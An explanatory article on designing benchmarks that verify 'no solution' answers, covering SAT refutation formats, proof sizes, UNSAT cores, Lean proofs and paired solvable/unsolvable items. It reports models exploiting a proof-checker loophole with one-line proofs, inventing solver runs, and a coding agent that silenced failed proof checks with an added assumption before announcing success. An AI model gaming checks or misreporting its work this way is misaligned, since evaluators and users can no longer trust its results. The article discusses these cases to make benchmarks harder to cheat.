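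Checking a witness can itself require a proof. Problem 3 of the same olympiad concerns functions f on the positive whole numbers for which f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b. The task is to find the smallest c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every n, and the answer is 4. One function shows that c can't be smaller. It is 1 for odd numbers, 16 for 4 and 2 for all other even numbers, so f(4) is four times 4. But the divisibility condition covers infinitely many pairs a and b, so a program can't try them all. Showing that the function meets the condition takes a small proof, which considers odd a, a = 4 and the remaining even a separately.

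OpenAI's models settled a much larger question of this kind in the fall of 2026. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power such that two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω arithmetic operations. The usual method takes about n³. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, his method takes about n^2.81 operations. Anyone can check his formulas by expanding them, and they prove that ω is at most 2.81.

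Further work had lowered this bound to about 2.371 by 2024, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2, according to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. On October 2, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4 when the entries are complex numbers. The proof showed that sufficiently fast methods exist but did not include one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then constructed such methods explicitly. For any γ above zero, the number of operations his algorithm uses to multiply integer matrices grows no faster than n^(9/4 + γ).

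None of this ruled out a faster method. Three other researchers proved that this type of argument cannot give anything better than 9/4, but as Maier points out, their result is not a lower bound for all algorithms. Decades of earlier effort had stalled near 2.371 even though the true value was well below it, so a stalled search is weak evidence that no faster method exists.

The lower bound needed a different proof, which OpenAI released on November 24 in a 111-page paper. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than another new theorem allows. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the paper also contains a lower bound on the number of logic gates needed to find duplicates in a list, a type of result researchers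 had failed to obtain since the early 1970s. OpenAI formalized the value of the exponent in Lean.

A benchmark could ask for a matrix multiplication scheme that beats a stated exponent, and a program could check the scheme by expanding its formulas, as it can with Strassen's scheme. If the benchmark asked for ω, the lower limit on such exponents, the grader would have to take an answer such as "9/4" on trust or require a proof that nothing faster exists.

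## Asking for a proof that no solution exists

Proving the lower bound on ω needed new mathematics, but standard ways of writing and checking impossibility proofs already exist for logical formulas. They exist because engineers who use SAT solvers want evidence when a solver returns "unsatisfiable". Benchmark designers can ask for such a proof too. A program can then check a "no" as reliably as a "yes", although the proof may be far too long for a language model to write.

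Repeating a search with a second program gives weaker evidence than a proof. In *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations*, Bright, Keita and Stevens (2025) mention two exhaustive searches for mathematical objects that missed some of them, even though an independent search had confirmed the results. They repeated a different exhaustive search with a SAT solver because a solver can also produce a certificate that its list is complete. A simpler program can check that certificate, so nobody has to trust the search.

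### A refutation in two lines

Resolution, the proof rule from the first section, refutes the four-clause formula in three steps. It derives "x" from (x or y) and (x or not y), then "not x" from (not x or y) and (not x or not y), and finally the empty clause from those two results. Modern solvers write more compact proofs that rely on unit propagation.

A unit clause has only one literal, so every satisfying assignment must make that literal true. Unit propagation repeatedly makes the literal of each unit clause true and removes the opposite literal from all other clauses, which may create new unit clauses. It stops when nothing changes or when a clause has lost all its literals, which is called a conflict. To check a new clause, a program assumes that all the clause's literals are false and then propagates. If it reaches a conflict, the new clause follows from the earlier ones.

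In solvers' files, each variable is a number, a minus sign means "not", and a 0 ends each list. With x as 1 and y as 2, the formula looks like this:

| Clause number | Clause | In the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x or y | 1 2 0 |
| 2 | x or not y | 1 -2 0 |
| 3 | not x or y | -1 2 0 |
| 4 | not x or not y | -1 -2 0 |

The two-step refutation from the first section, which comes from Philipp, takes two lines in the LRAT format:

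```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which contains only the literal 1, meaning x. The numbers after the first 0 are hints, which list the clauses the checker uses, in order. The checker assumes that x is false, propagates through clause 1 and reaches a conflict at clause 2. The second line has no literals before its first 0, so it adds the empty clause, with clauses 5, 3 and 4 as its hints.

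### What DRAT adds, and what the hints save

DRAT, the older format, has no clause numbers or hints. In DRAT the same refutation is "1 0" followed by "0", and the checker has to find the useful clauses itself. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016), the report that introduced LRAT, says that checking a single step in a large proof can require propagating thousands of unit clauses.

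Both formats also allow clauses to be deleted, which keeps the checker's memory use small. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) reports checking a 491-gigabyte refutation in which at most 0.2% of the added clauses were in use at any one time. Deletions need no justification, since removing a clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

A third kind of step adds a clause that does not follow from the others. It can rule out some satisfying assignments, but never all of them. Take a formula whose only clause is (x or y). The clause "x" doesn't follow from it, because the formula is also true when x is false and y is true. Adding "x" rules out that assignment, but switching x to true gives one that satisfies both clauses, because neither contains "not x".

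The general rule, resolution asymmetric tautology (RAT), allows a new clause C if C contains a literal p that passes a check. For every clause D that contains the opposite of p, unit propagation must show that the formula implies the clause made of C and the rest of D. Suppose an assignment satisfies the old formula but makes C false. Switching p to true makes C true, and the only clauses it could make false are those that contain the opposite of p. Each such clause D stays true, because the check showed that either C or the rest of D must be true, and C was false before the switch. The new assignment therefore satisfies both the old formula and C. A satisfiable formula thus stays satisfiable after every step, so a proof that starts from one can never reach the empty clause.

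An LRAT checker only has to look up the named clauses and confirm that they work as the hints indicate, so it is small enough to be proved correct. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues produced two verified checkers, one in Coq and one in ACL2, which are systems for writing computer-checked proofs. A SAT solver writes a DRAT file, an unverified program called DRAT-trim adds the hints, and a verified checker checks the result. The solver and DRAT-trim don't have to be correct, since a bad hint only makes the last check fail. This matters because Philipp's project found errors in three proof checkers, including DRAT-trim, that could make them accept invalid proofs.

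A grader should also check the proof against its own copy of the formula. Philipp's project found that one solver, built for a richer kind of logic, wrote valid proofs for a different problem from the one it was given. A language model that copies out a formula before refuting it could make the same mistake, perhaps by dropping a "not".

### Pigeons and holes

A refutation can be impractically long even when the reason no solution exists is obvious. If ten pigeons have nine holes, at least two must share a hole. The formula for placing them without sharing has one variable for each pigeon and hole, meaning "this pigeon is in this hole". For each pigeon, one clause requires it to be in some hole. For each hole and each pair of pigeons, another clause forbids the pair to share that hole. Ten pigeons and nine holes give 90 variables and 415 clauses.

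Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution refutations of these pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially. As Arteche and colleagues state the result, every refutation for n + 1 pigeons and n holes has a size of at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero, once n is large. The formula has only about n³/2 clauses. *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019) notes that refutations of exponential length exist, so the shortest ones grow no faster than exponentially. Resolution can only combine statements about which pigeon is in which hole, and has no way to count the pigeons.

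Stephen Cook found a much shorter proof by allowing new variables. If the ten pigeons did fit into the nine holes, we could remove the last pigeon and the last hole, and move any other pigeon in the removed hole to the hole that the removed pigeon left empty. Nine pigeons would then fit into eight holes. Repeating this leads to two pigeons in one hole, which is impossible. Each new variable means "pigeon p is in hole h after the move". It is true if p was already in h, or if p was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in h. The proof uses these definitions to derive the clauses of the smaller formula.

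The number of clauses in Cook's proof grows like n⁴. Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, reduced this to about 2.5n³ for large n, and for nine holes that term is about 1,800 clauses. DRAT can express such proofs because its RAT steps can define new variables. But Grosof and colleagues point out that leading solvers essentially search only for resolution proofs of these formulas, so a solver can write an enormous file even though a short DRAT proof exists.

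*Cirquent calculus deepened* (2007) recounts that the pigeonhole formulas also have proofs of polynomial length in systems whose lines can be any logical formula, instead of only clauses. But some extensions of resolution still require long proofs. In *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle in resolution*, Braun (2026) studied one that can also reason about whether sums are odd or even. With substantial help from Claude and GPT models, he proved that it requires proofs of nearly exponential length for a version of the pigeonhole formulas. The theorem starts at 2³² holes, or about four billion, so it does not cover formulas small enough for a benchmark.

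### From megabytes to petabytes

The best-known enormous proof that no solution exists concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The numbers from 1 to N can be divided into two groups so that neither contains all three numbers of a triple if N is at most 7,824, but not if N is 7,825 or more. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used 800 processor cores for about two days to prove that no such division exists for 7,825. Their DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes. They published a 68-gigabyte file from which others could rebuild it, but according to Szeider, the download link was dead by August 2026.

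A year later, *Schur Number Five* (2017) set a larger record, with a proof that takes up over two petabytes (2,000 terabytes) even when compressed. The whole numbers from 1 to 160 can be divided into five groups so that no group contains two numbers and their sum. The paper proves that this is impossible once the range extends to 161 or beyond.

The table compares the refutations with witnesses for the largest solvable case of the same question. The first three sizes are from Szeider's experiments.

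| Question | Witness for the last "yes" | Refutation for the first "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Can every pigeon have one of nine holes to itself? | 9 pigeons: a list of 9 holes | 10 pigeons: 63.4 megabytes |
| Can a group of people avoid having four who all know each other and four who are all strangers? | 17 people: a mark for each of 136 pairs | 18 people: 85.5 gigabytes |
| Can we color the numbers red and blue with no 3 evenly spaced red ones and no 18 evenly spaced blue ones? | 311 colors | 312 numbers: 25.9 terabytes |
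| Can two groups avoid Pythagorean triples? | 7,824 group labels | 7,825 numbers: almost 200 terabytes |
| Can five groups avoid sums? | 160 group labels | 161 numbers: over 2 petabytes |

Hints make checking simpler but files larger. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a rebuilt version of the Pythagorean proof that grew from 175 to 389 terabytes when a program added hints. Solving the problem again took 508 days of processor time, and checking the proof with the verified checker took 2,608 days. Checkers have improved since then. *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) reports that checking the Schur proof took about 36 years of processor time.

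Even the smallest refutation in the table, at 63.4 megabytes, is far too long for a language model to write out. At four characters per token, it is about 16 million tokens. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) allowed models without special reasoning training 16,384 tokens per answer, about a thousandth of that. A refutation of this size is quick to check. The fastest verified checker in Szeider's comparison needed 0.14 seconds of processor time for the pigeonhole file.

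Many benchmark formulas are small enough to avoid the problem. With ten variables, the most that Hazra and colleagues used, a refutation never needs more than 1,023 new clauses. Splitting into cases on every variable gives at most 1,024 final cases, each of which makes some clause false. Resolution can merge these cases two at a time, adding at most one new clause per merge. A typical refutation is much shorter, because most cases make a clause false before all ten variables have values. For 20 variables, the same argument gives a limit of about a million clauses, so a benchmark builder should run a solver and measure the actual lengths.

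Those lengths depend on the solver and the format, and the problem may have a much shorter proof of another kind. For example, the 85.5-gigabyte refutation shows that any 18 people include four who all know each other or four who are all strangers. The usual proof takes a few lines if we already know that any nine people include three who all know each other or four who are all strangers, and that the same is true with "know each other" and "are strangers" swapped. Any one of the 18 either knows at least nine of the other 17 or is a stranger to at least nine. If the person knows nine, those nine include either four who are all strangers or three who all know each other, and those three make four with the original person. If the person is a stranger to nine, the same argument works with the terms swapped.

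### Models that had to write proofs

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 language models on writing proofs that a program could check. One task in its benchmark, ProofGrid, has 300 problems, most of them made from an unsatisfiable set of clauses. The model usually had to prove that all but one of the clauses imply the negation of the one left out, which amounts to refuting the full set. More than 95% of the sets had at most 100 clauses, and automated provers had found a resolution proof with fewer than 300 steps for every problem.

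Writing every small step would have made the proofs too long, so the researchers designed a simpler language. A proof can make a temporary assumption, and each ordinary step states a conclusion and names up to five earlier lines that it follows from. A SAT solver checks whether the conclusion follows from those lines. Before the researchers added this limit, OpenAI models had submitted one-line proofs that derived the goal from all the premises at once. Such a line is correct whenever the goal is provable, so it provides no more evidence than answering "no", and the solver has to prove the entire result itself.

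A model could still get around the limit by joining the premises into longer and longer statements, five at a time, and then deriving the goal from the last one. Arkoudas and Batzoglou saw no model do this and suggest also limiting how many joined premises a step may use. LRAT doesn't have this loophole because its checker can only follow forced values. A single line with the empty clause passes only if unit propagation alone refutes the formula.

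The table gives results for some of the models, with and without automatic repair of small syntax errors.

| Model | Valid proofs after repair | Valid proofs as written |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 48% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 37% | 33% |
| o3 | 22% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1% |

o4-mini labeled most of SATBench's unsatisfiable puzzles correctly. The two sets of problems differ too much for a direct comparison, but a score of 6% is possible here only because a model earns nothing for saying that the claim is true.

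The strongest models did very well on problems made up of long chains of implications, but no model reached 40% on problems that involve counting. Arkoudas and Batzoglou illustrate the counting problems with a small example, which we can retell as four people choosing among three desks. The first person can use desk A or C, the second A or B, the third only B, and the fourth B or C. Each person needs their own desk. Four people can't fit at three desks, but neither number appears in any single condition. In this example, a chain of forced choices starting with the third person at B also leads to a contradiction, but larger examples may have no such starting point.

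Problems about odd and even numbers, known as Tseitin formulas, were also hard. At any party, the number of guests who have shaken an odd number of hands is even, because every handshake adds one to the counts of two people. The formulas describe a party where that number is odd. Each condition concerns one guest and can be met on its own, and the contradiction appears only when all the counts are added up.

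Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare this with the weakness of resolution, which also has no means of counting. The comparison is limited because the theorem on resolution's difficulty with counting is about how proofs grow, and every problem in this task has a resolution proof of fewer than 300 steps. The models either didn't find a short proof or made a mistake in writing it. Problem size doesn't explain the difference between families, because some of the easier families had larger problems.

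OpenAI's o3 returned an empty proof for one problem, with a note that the problem was too complex. This scores zero, the same as a wrong proof, although it is more honest. GPT-5.2 also returned an empty proof, with a comment that the claim was false and an assignment that supposedly showed this. The claim was true, so the assignment had to be wrong. A program can catch this error by evaluating the premises.

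Many of the invalid proofs failed on very simple steps. GPT-5.2 once derived "A15" from "A16 or A15". For nine leading models, the researchers took one invalid step from each proof with a logical error and asked the model that wrote it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected every step and gave suitable counterexamples, so they evidently could recognize the errors when shown one step alone. The counterexamples matter because every step in the test was invalid, and a model that always answered "does not follow" would also have rejected them all. A builder can find out how much of the failure comes from such slips by returning the checker's first error message to the model and letting it try again.

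The newest models in the study date from early 2026. OpenAI's Lean proof about matrix multiplication, from later that year, shows that AI systems can now write far more demanding formal proofs. The scores above are therefore more useful for comparing problem families than for judging current systems.

### Naming the clauses that conflict

An UNSAT core is a much shorter answer than a refutation. For a formula with 100 clauses, the system only has to identify which of them conflict. *SATQuest* includes finding a core among its five tasks. Its formulas come in 140 pairs, one satisfiable and one not, with 3 to 16 variables and four times as many clauses as variables. For each unsatisfiable formula, the model has to write a string with a 1 for each clause in the core and a 0 for each of the others. In another task, the model has to find a minimal set of clauses whose removal makes the formula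 satisfiable.

The core must be minimal, meaning that removing any one of its clauses makes the rest satisfiable. A grader can check this by running a solver on the full core, then again with each clause removed in turn. With 64 clauses, the most in SATQuest, this takes at most 65 runs. The grader accepts any minimal core.

The solver still has to show that the core is unsatisfiable, because the list of clauses doesn't prove it. With 16 variables this is easy, as there are only 65,536 assignments to try. For larger cores, the grader can ask the solver for an LRAT refutation and check it.

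Of the nine models tested, o3-mini did best, with 56% across all tasks and formats. Almost every model did worst on the two tasks about minimal sets. Zhao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label three models' errors on 20 formulas per task. On minimal cores, it labeled all 20 of QwQ-32B's answers "fabricated execution", as well as 14 of DeepSeek R1's and 10 of o3-mini's. That label covers both invented solver runs and any false statement that a clause is satisfied, so some of these answers may contain ordinary mistakes. A human expert checked only a tenth of the labels.

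A core can be easy to guess. If the grader doesn't require it to be minimal, listing every clause is correct for every unsatisfiable formula, and the answer is again no better than a bare "no". Requiring a minimal core prevents this only if some clauses can be removed while leaving the formula unsatisfiable. The four-clause formula has no such clauses, and neither do the pigeonhole formulas. Removing a clause from a pigeonhole formula either means one pigeon no longer needs a hole or lets two pigeons share a particular hole, and the other pigeons then fit. So the minimal core for ten pigeons and nine holes consists of all 415 clauses, and a string of 415 ones earns full marks, even though resolution refutations of pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially.

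Before using cores as answers, a builder should therefore compute what fraction of each formula's clauses are in its smallest known core, and drop the items where nearly all of them are. Adding clauses that are not part of the conflict makes guessing harder, provided they use the same variables, since a system can otherwise set them aside without reasoning about the conflict. The builder can also score simple guesses, such as listing every clause or only the shortest ones.

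Even a correct minimal core is weaker evidence of reasoning than a refutation, because a system may find the right clauses by noticing that they mention the same few variables, without working out why they conflict. But such a guess has to be right about every clause, so it is much less likely to succeed than a yes-or-no guess.

### Explanations in prose

A system can also explain in ordinary language why no solution exists, and another model can grade the explanation, as SATBench's judge did. This works for any subject and allows short arguments, such as "four people can't fit at three desks", that would be long as resolution proofs. But the grade then depends on another model's judgment, which may be too lenient.

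ProofGrid's proof-checking task could supply proofs for the test suggested earlier, which counts how many refutations with one altered step a judge accepts. In 53 of its 300 proofs, the researchers made a step invalid and used a SAT solver to confirm that it was wrong. The builder could also use the unaltered proofs to check whether a judge is too strict. To test a judge under realistic conditions, the builder would have to rewrite the proofs as prose, and a persuasive style may make the errors harder to see.

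### Proofs in Lean

The proof language Lean can express nearly any mathematical argument, including counting and induction, so a Lean proof of the pigeonhole principle can be short for any number of pigeons. Lean can also express the problem itself, such as "no such seating plan exists", which avoids relying on a formula that may not mean the same thing.

Szeider's tool, lrat-catcher, turns a solver's LRAT refutation into a Lean theorem. It uses a checker written in Lean, together with a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable whenever the checker accepts a refutation, so running the checker once is enough. The checker can read the refutation while the solver is still producing it, so nobody has to store the file. An existing Lean command instead repeats every step of the refutation inside Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks all proofs, and it ran out of memory on the 63.4-megabyte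 pigeonhole file.

This takes about 15 times as much processor time as the fastest verified checker outside Lean. In the largest experiment, the tool read 174 terabytes of refutations, and all of them passed. They were for a geometry theorem which states that any 30 points with no three on a line include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. Szeider does not claim to have finished proving the theorem, because an earlier version of the tool had recorded the results as assumptions that could not all be true, and fixing this would require solving everything again.

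Five smaller case studies produced complete theorems, each with a proof that the formula correctly represents the mathematical problem. One of them confirms that a published count of queen placements on a 16-by-16 chessboard should have been 371 instead of 43, as an earlier study using SAT solvers had found.

A user of such a theorem still has to trust Lean's compiler, among other things. Lean runs the checker as compiled code and records the result as an additional axiom, so a compiler error could produce a false theorem. The additional axiom matters for a benchmark because graders often check a Lean proof's axioms to catch cheating. A grader that allows only Lean's three standard axioms would reject every theorem from lrat-catcher, while one that allows any axiom would accept a proof that assumes its conclusion. The grader needs a list of permitted kinds of axiom and must confirm that the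 system hasn't changed the statement. Philipp cites a report of a coding agent that silenced failed proof checks by adding an assumption and then announced success.

### When the model can run a solver

A model with access to a computer can install a SAT solver, run it on the formula and submit the resulting LRAT file. This refutation is as valid as one the model wrote line by line. But the model's own contribution, as in the solver tests described earlier, is mainly translating the problem into a formula.

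Whether a proof produced with a solver should count depends on what the benchmark is for. Someone who wants an assistant to answer timetable questions reliably has no reason to forbid solvers, since a good engineer would use one. To test reasoning without outside help, the designer has to remove the tools, as Zhao and colleagues did, and use formulas with short refutations.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou instead tried to make tools useless. They left plain satisfiability out of ProofGrid because a model can hand it to a solver, and argued that a model could not realistically build a complete proof system during a task. That argument is weaker for agents that have time and can run code. Arkoudas and Batzoglou produced reference proofs for their checking task by running an automated prover and translating its output into their language, and an agent could do the same. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes an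 agent that wrote an entire solver for formulas with equations, without any human-written code.

The agent in *LLM2SMT* also had to make its solver output a Lean proof for each unsatisfiable input, which was probably the hardest part of the project. The agent had trouble identifying which of the solver's steps belonged in the proof. For one family of problems, the researchers eventually wrote an example proof themselves, after which the agent could include such proofs in its output. Because a system can find the right answer and still struggle to prove it, a benchmark that requires refutations should record correct answers with invalid proofs separately from wrong answers.

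If a benchmark allows solvers, it should also report what the solver achieves alone. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) does this for 244 mathematics problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in solver that tries to fill in missing proof steps. The researchers first submitted empty proofs, and the solver completed 95 of them. With hints from language models, the total rose to 153. The models contributed 58 problems, but reporting only the total, 63%, would have credited them with all 153.

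Designers can also look for problems that have a short proof but on which ordinary solvers fail. For example, a standard solver gets stuck on a pigeonhole formula with a few dozen pigeons, but a model that recognizes the formula can write a program that prints Cook's proof. Pigeonhole formulas are too well known to be a good test, since Grosof and colleagues have published a program that writes the proofs. Designers would need less familiar counting problems, with the variables renamed and the clauses shuffled, and should first run several solvers on each problem to confirm that the solvers fail.

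## Pairing solvable and unsolvable versions of a problem

A benchmark that accepts "no" without a proof can still stop a system from earning points through habit or surface cues. The builder uses paired items, in which each unsolvable problem has a solvable partner that differs by one small edit, and gives credit only when the system answers both correctly. A system that judges formulas by their length will give both the same answer, so it will always get one wrong.

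### Building a pair

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained NeuroSAT, a neural network, on pairs of solvable and unsolvable formulas, each formula with a one-word label. They point out that crude statistics can predict every label in some collections of formulas. A network trained on such a collection would be unlikely to work on any other.

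Their program builds a formula by adding random clauses one at a time, with a little over four literals each on average, and runs a SAT solver after each addition. It stops when a new clause makes the formula unsatisfiable. It then flips one literal in that clause, by adding or removing a "not", to get the satisfiable partner.

Flipping any literal in the last clause makes the formula satisfiable. Before the program added that clause, at least one assignment satisfied the formula. Every such assignment makes the new clause false, since otherwise the formula would still be satisfiable. All the literals in a false clause are false, so flipping any one of them makes the clause true. In the four-clause formula from the first section, only x = y = true satisfies the first three clauses, and it makes the fourth, (not x or not y), false. Flipping a literal turns the fourth clause into either (x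 or not y) or (not x or y), and both are true when x and y are true.

With 40 variables, each formula has almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literals, and the two formulas in a pair differ in only one literal. Selsam and colleagues also tried to train an LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input in sequence, on these formulas. Its accuracy never got above 50%, even on its training set.

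A builder can also start from an existing unsatisfiable formula. Zhang and colleagues did this with a script that flips a literal in a random clause, then replaces a literal with one from another variable, and finally deletes a clause, stopping as soon as a solver finds the formula satisfiable. They obtained a satisfiable partner for every formula.

Deletion is never necessary, though. If deleting a clause makes a formula satisfiable, then by the argument above, flipping any literal in that clause does too. A builder can therefore remove each clause in turn, run a solver on the rest, and flip a literal in a clause whose removal makes the formula satisfiable. If no clause passes this test, no single edit of these three types can work, because the other clauses are already unsatisfiable. This happens when a formula contains two contradictions with no clause in common. Pairs made by one edit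 therefore include only problems that become solvable when one clause is removed. A real timetable may be impossible for five separate reasons, and a system's score on these pairs is a poor guide to how it would handle such a timetable.

### Scoring both members

The accurate differentiation rate (ADR), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, is the share of pairs in which a system labels both members correctly. Let rS be its accuracy on the satisfiable members and rU its accuracy on the unsatisfiable ones. The system can't be right about both members more often than it is right about either, so ADR is at most the smaller of rS and rU. It makes an error on a share 1 − rS of the satisfiable members and 1 − rU of the unsatisfiable ones. Even if these errors never fall in the same pair, they spoil only (1 − rS) + (1 − rU) of the pairs. So

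max(0, rS + rU − 1) ≤ ADR ≤ min(rS, rU).

A system that always gives the same answer has an ADR of zero, as does any fixed rule that depends only on what the two members share, such as their number of variables. A system that ignores the formulas and answers "no" at random with probability g gets both members right with probability g(1 − g), which is at most 0.25. If a system finds a solution for a share w of the satisfiable members and answers "no" whenever its search fails, then rS = w and rU = 1. Both bounds equal w, so its ADR is w.

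| System | rS | rU | Balanced accuracy | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds 80% of solutions, otherwise answers "no" | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Finds 80% of solutions, refutes every unsolvable item, otherwise gives no answer | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The last two rows are identical, although one system refuted every unsolvable version and the other refuted none. Pairing removes the reward for favoring one label and for using most surface cues, but a high ADR doesn't show that a system refuted even one unsolvable version.

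NeuroSAT is a real example of the third row. On formulas with 40 variables, it correctly classified 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones, so its ADR on complete pairs must be between 0.69 and 0.73. Selsam and colleagues could extract a satisfying assignment from the network's internal state for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. They found that it outputs "unsatisfiable" with low confidence until it finds a solution, and never outputs "unsatisfiable" with high confidence. It also solved more formulas when it ran longer. On satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, it solved under 10% in the number of steps used in training and 25% in four times as many. So a system can do well on carefully matched pairs by getting better at finding solutions, without learning to recognize a contradiction.

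ADR contains some information that the two accuracies lack. Suppose three systems all have rS = rU = 0.5. The first tosses a coin and has an ADR of 0.25. The second gets both members right in half of the pairs and both wrong in the rest, so its ADR is 0.5. The third answers "yes" to both members in half of the pairs and "no" to both in the rest, so its ADR is zero. Zhang and colleagues write ADR as rS × rU plus a covariance, which is positive when a system tends to be right about both members together. A strongly negative covariance suggests that the system is responding to something the members share. Testers can show this by reporting how many pairs had both answers right, only the satisfiable one, only the unsatisfiable one, or neither.

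### Results on paired formulas

Zhang and colleagues turned to pairs because their first test, on random formulas with 75 variables, was hard to interpret. Most of their 12 models were right nearly every time at a clause density of 3.5, where every formula was satisfiable. At densities of 5.0 and above, where no formula was satisfiable, most models' accuracy fell toward zero, and only GPT-5 and o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, stayed much higher. GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" less often as density rose, but its rate fell later and more gradually than the actual share of satisfiable formulas.

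The prompt also asked each model how many times it had chosen a value and backtracked. A solver makes by far the most choices near the density where half the formulas are satisfiable. The models' reported numbers showed no such peak, so they can't be used as evidence of how much the models searched.

The second test used the unsatisfiable formulas mentioned earlier, with densities of 3.5 to 4.0 and 70 formulas at each of 13 sizes from 5 to 140 variables. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables on. The reasoning models did better than the others, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku failed almost completely on larger formulas. Since all of these formulas were labeled unsatisfiable, the researchers then paired each one with a satisfiable formula.

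On the pairs, most models' ADR was close to 1 for the smallest formulas. With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 was about 50% accurate, and the ADR of the models without reasoning training was usually below 0.2, which is worse than random guessing. At 50% accuracy, an ADR of 0.2 means that the model gave the same answer to both formulas in 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

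GPT-5 had an ADR of 0.79 at 25 variables, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for 70 pairs. At 50 variables its ADR was 0.35, but only about 20% of the runs finished before the time limit, and Zhang and colleagues left this result out of their graph. The 0.35 probably covers only pairs in which both runs finished, because the ADR could not have been above 0.20 if unfinished runs had counted as errors. If there were 70 pairs, at most 14 were complete and about five were right, which is at most 7% of all pairs. With so few complete pairs, the true rate for such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 65%. The result is mainly evidence that GPT-5 usually ran out of time, and how well it would have done with more time is unknown.

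The researchers also made 70 pairs per size from formulas with two literals per clause, which GPT-5 handled well. The performance of DeepSeek's reasoning model dipped at 25 variables, and Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, failed on nearly all pairs with more than 10 variables.

To test whether the models' answers depended on how a problem was presented, Zhang and colleagues translated the pairs into vertex cover problems and packing puzzles. Vertex cover asks whether a given number of nodes can be chosen so that every link in a graph touches at least one of them. Across all models, 75.3% of the vertex cover answers and 80.2% of the packing answers matched those for the original formulas. The researchers interpret this agreement as a sign of stable decision rules, but a bias toward one answer would also produce it. A model that answers "yes" 85% of the time, whatever the problem,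 would give matching answers on 74.5% of items. GPT-5's ADR at 25 variables was only about 0.27 on vertex cover, so its skill did not carry over well.

Another test used graph coloring problems with 30 nodes. GPT-5's accuracy was 77% and its ADR was 0.60, and Zhang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that ordinary measures overstate reasoning. But the reported scores imply that rS was 0.76 and rU about 0.78. If errors on the two versions of a problem were unrelated, ADR would be 0.76 × 0.78, or 0.59. ADR is lower than accuracy because it requires two correct answers instead of one, so the gap is not evidence of any weakness beyond what the two accuracies already show.

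### How pairs give the answer away

An edit can reveal which formula in a pair is satisfiable. Zhang and colleagues used densities in steps of 0.1, so their original formulas with 50 variables have 175, 180, 185, 190, 195 or 200 clauses. If the script deletes a clause from a formula with 180, it leaves 179, a number that only a satisfiable partner can have. A system could use the clause count to answer correctly on every pair made by deletion without solving anything. Flipping a literal avoids this problem because it doesn't change the number of clauses.

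The position of the edited clause can also be a clue to whether the problem is solvable. Clause order did not affect NeuroSAT, but a language model reads the clauses from first to last. In the pairs that Selsam and colleagues built, the changed clause is added last. In the unsatisfiable version, every assignment that satisfies the other clauses makes all the literals in the last clause false. Variables tend to take the value that matches their more common form, with or without "not", so the literals in the last clause will often be in the less common form. A model could therefore beat guessing by comparing the last clause with the rest. Shuffling the clauses removes this advantage.

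Since only the satisfiable members have been edited, they may differ in other ways too, especially if the problems are stories and someone has rewritten a sentence. A builder can instead edit both members of each pair, making one flip that renders the first formula satisfiable and one that leaves the second unsatisfiable. The builder can then use the classifier test described earlier to look for remaining traces, provided that both members of a pair are on the same side of the train-test split.

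Even a perfect pair fails as a test if the system sees both members together. The system then only has to decide which one is satisfiable, so a random guess gets both answers right 50% of the time instead of 25%. If the builder deleted a clause, the shorter formula is the satisfiable one, because deleting a clause can't rule out any assignment. If the builder flipped a literal, the system can see which literal changed and guess that the satisfiable version is the one where that variable appears in its more common form, negated or not. A system that knows exactly one member is satisfiable could also find a satisfying assignment for that member and answer "no" to the other without looking at it. Testers should therefore present the members in separate sessions, in random order, and prevent agents from keeping notes or reading files that contain the other member.

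### Larger groups

A benchmark builder can make guessing even less likely to succeed by grouping k separate problems and giving credit only if all k answers are right. If a separate fair coin flip decides whether each problem is solvable, a system that guesses earns credit with probability 2^−k, even if it always gives the same answer. For ten problems, that is about one in a thousand.

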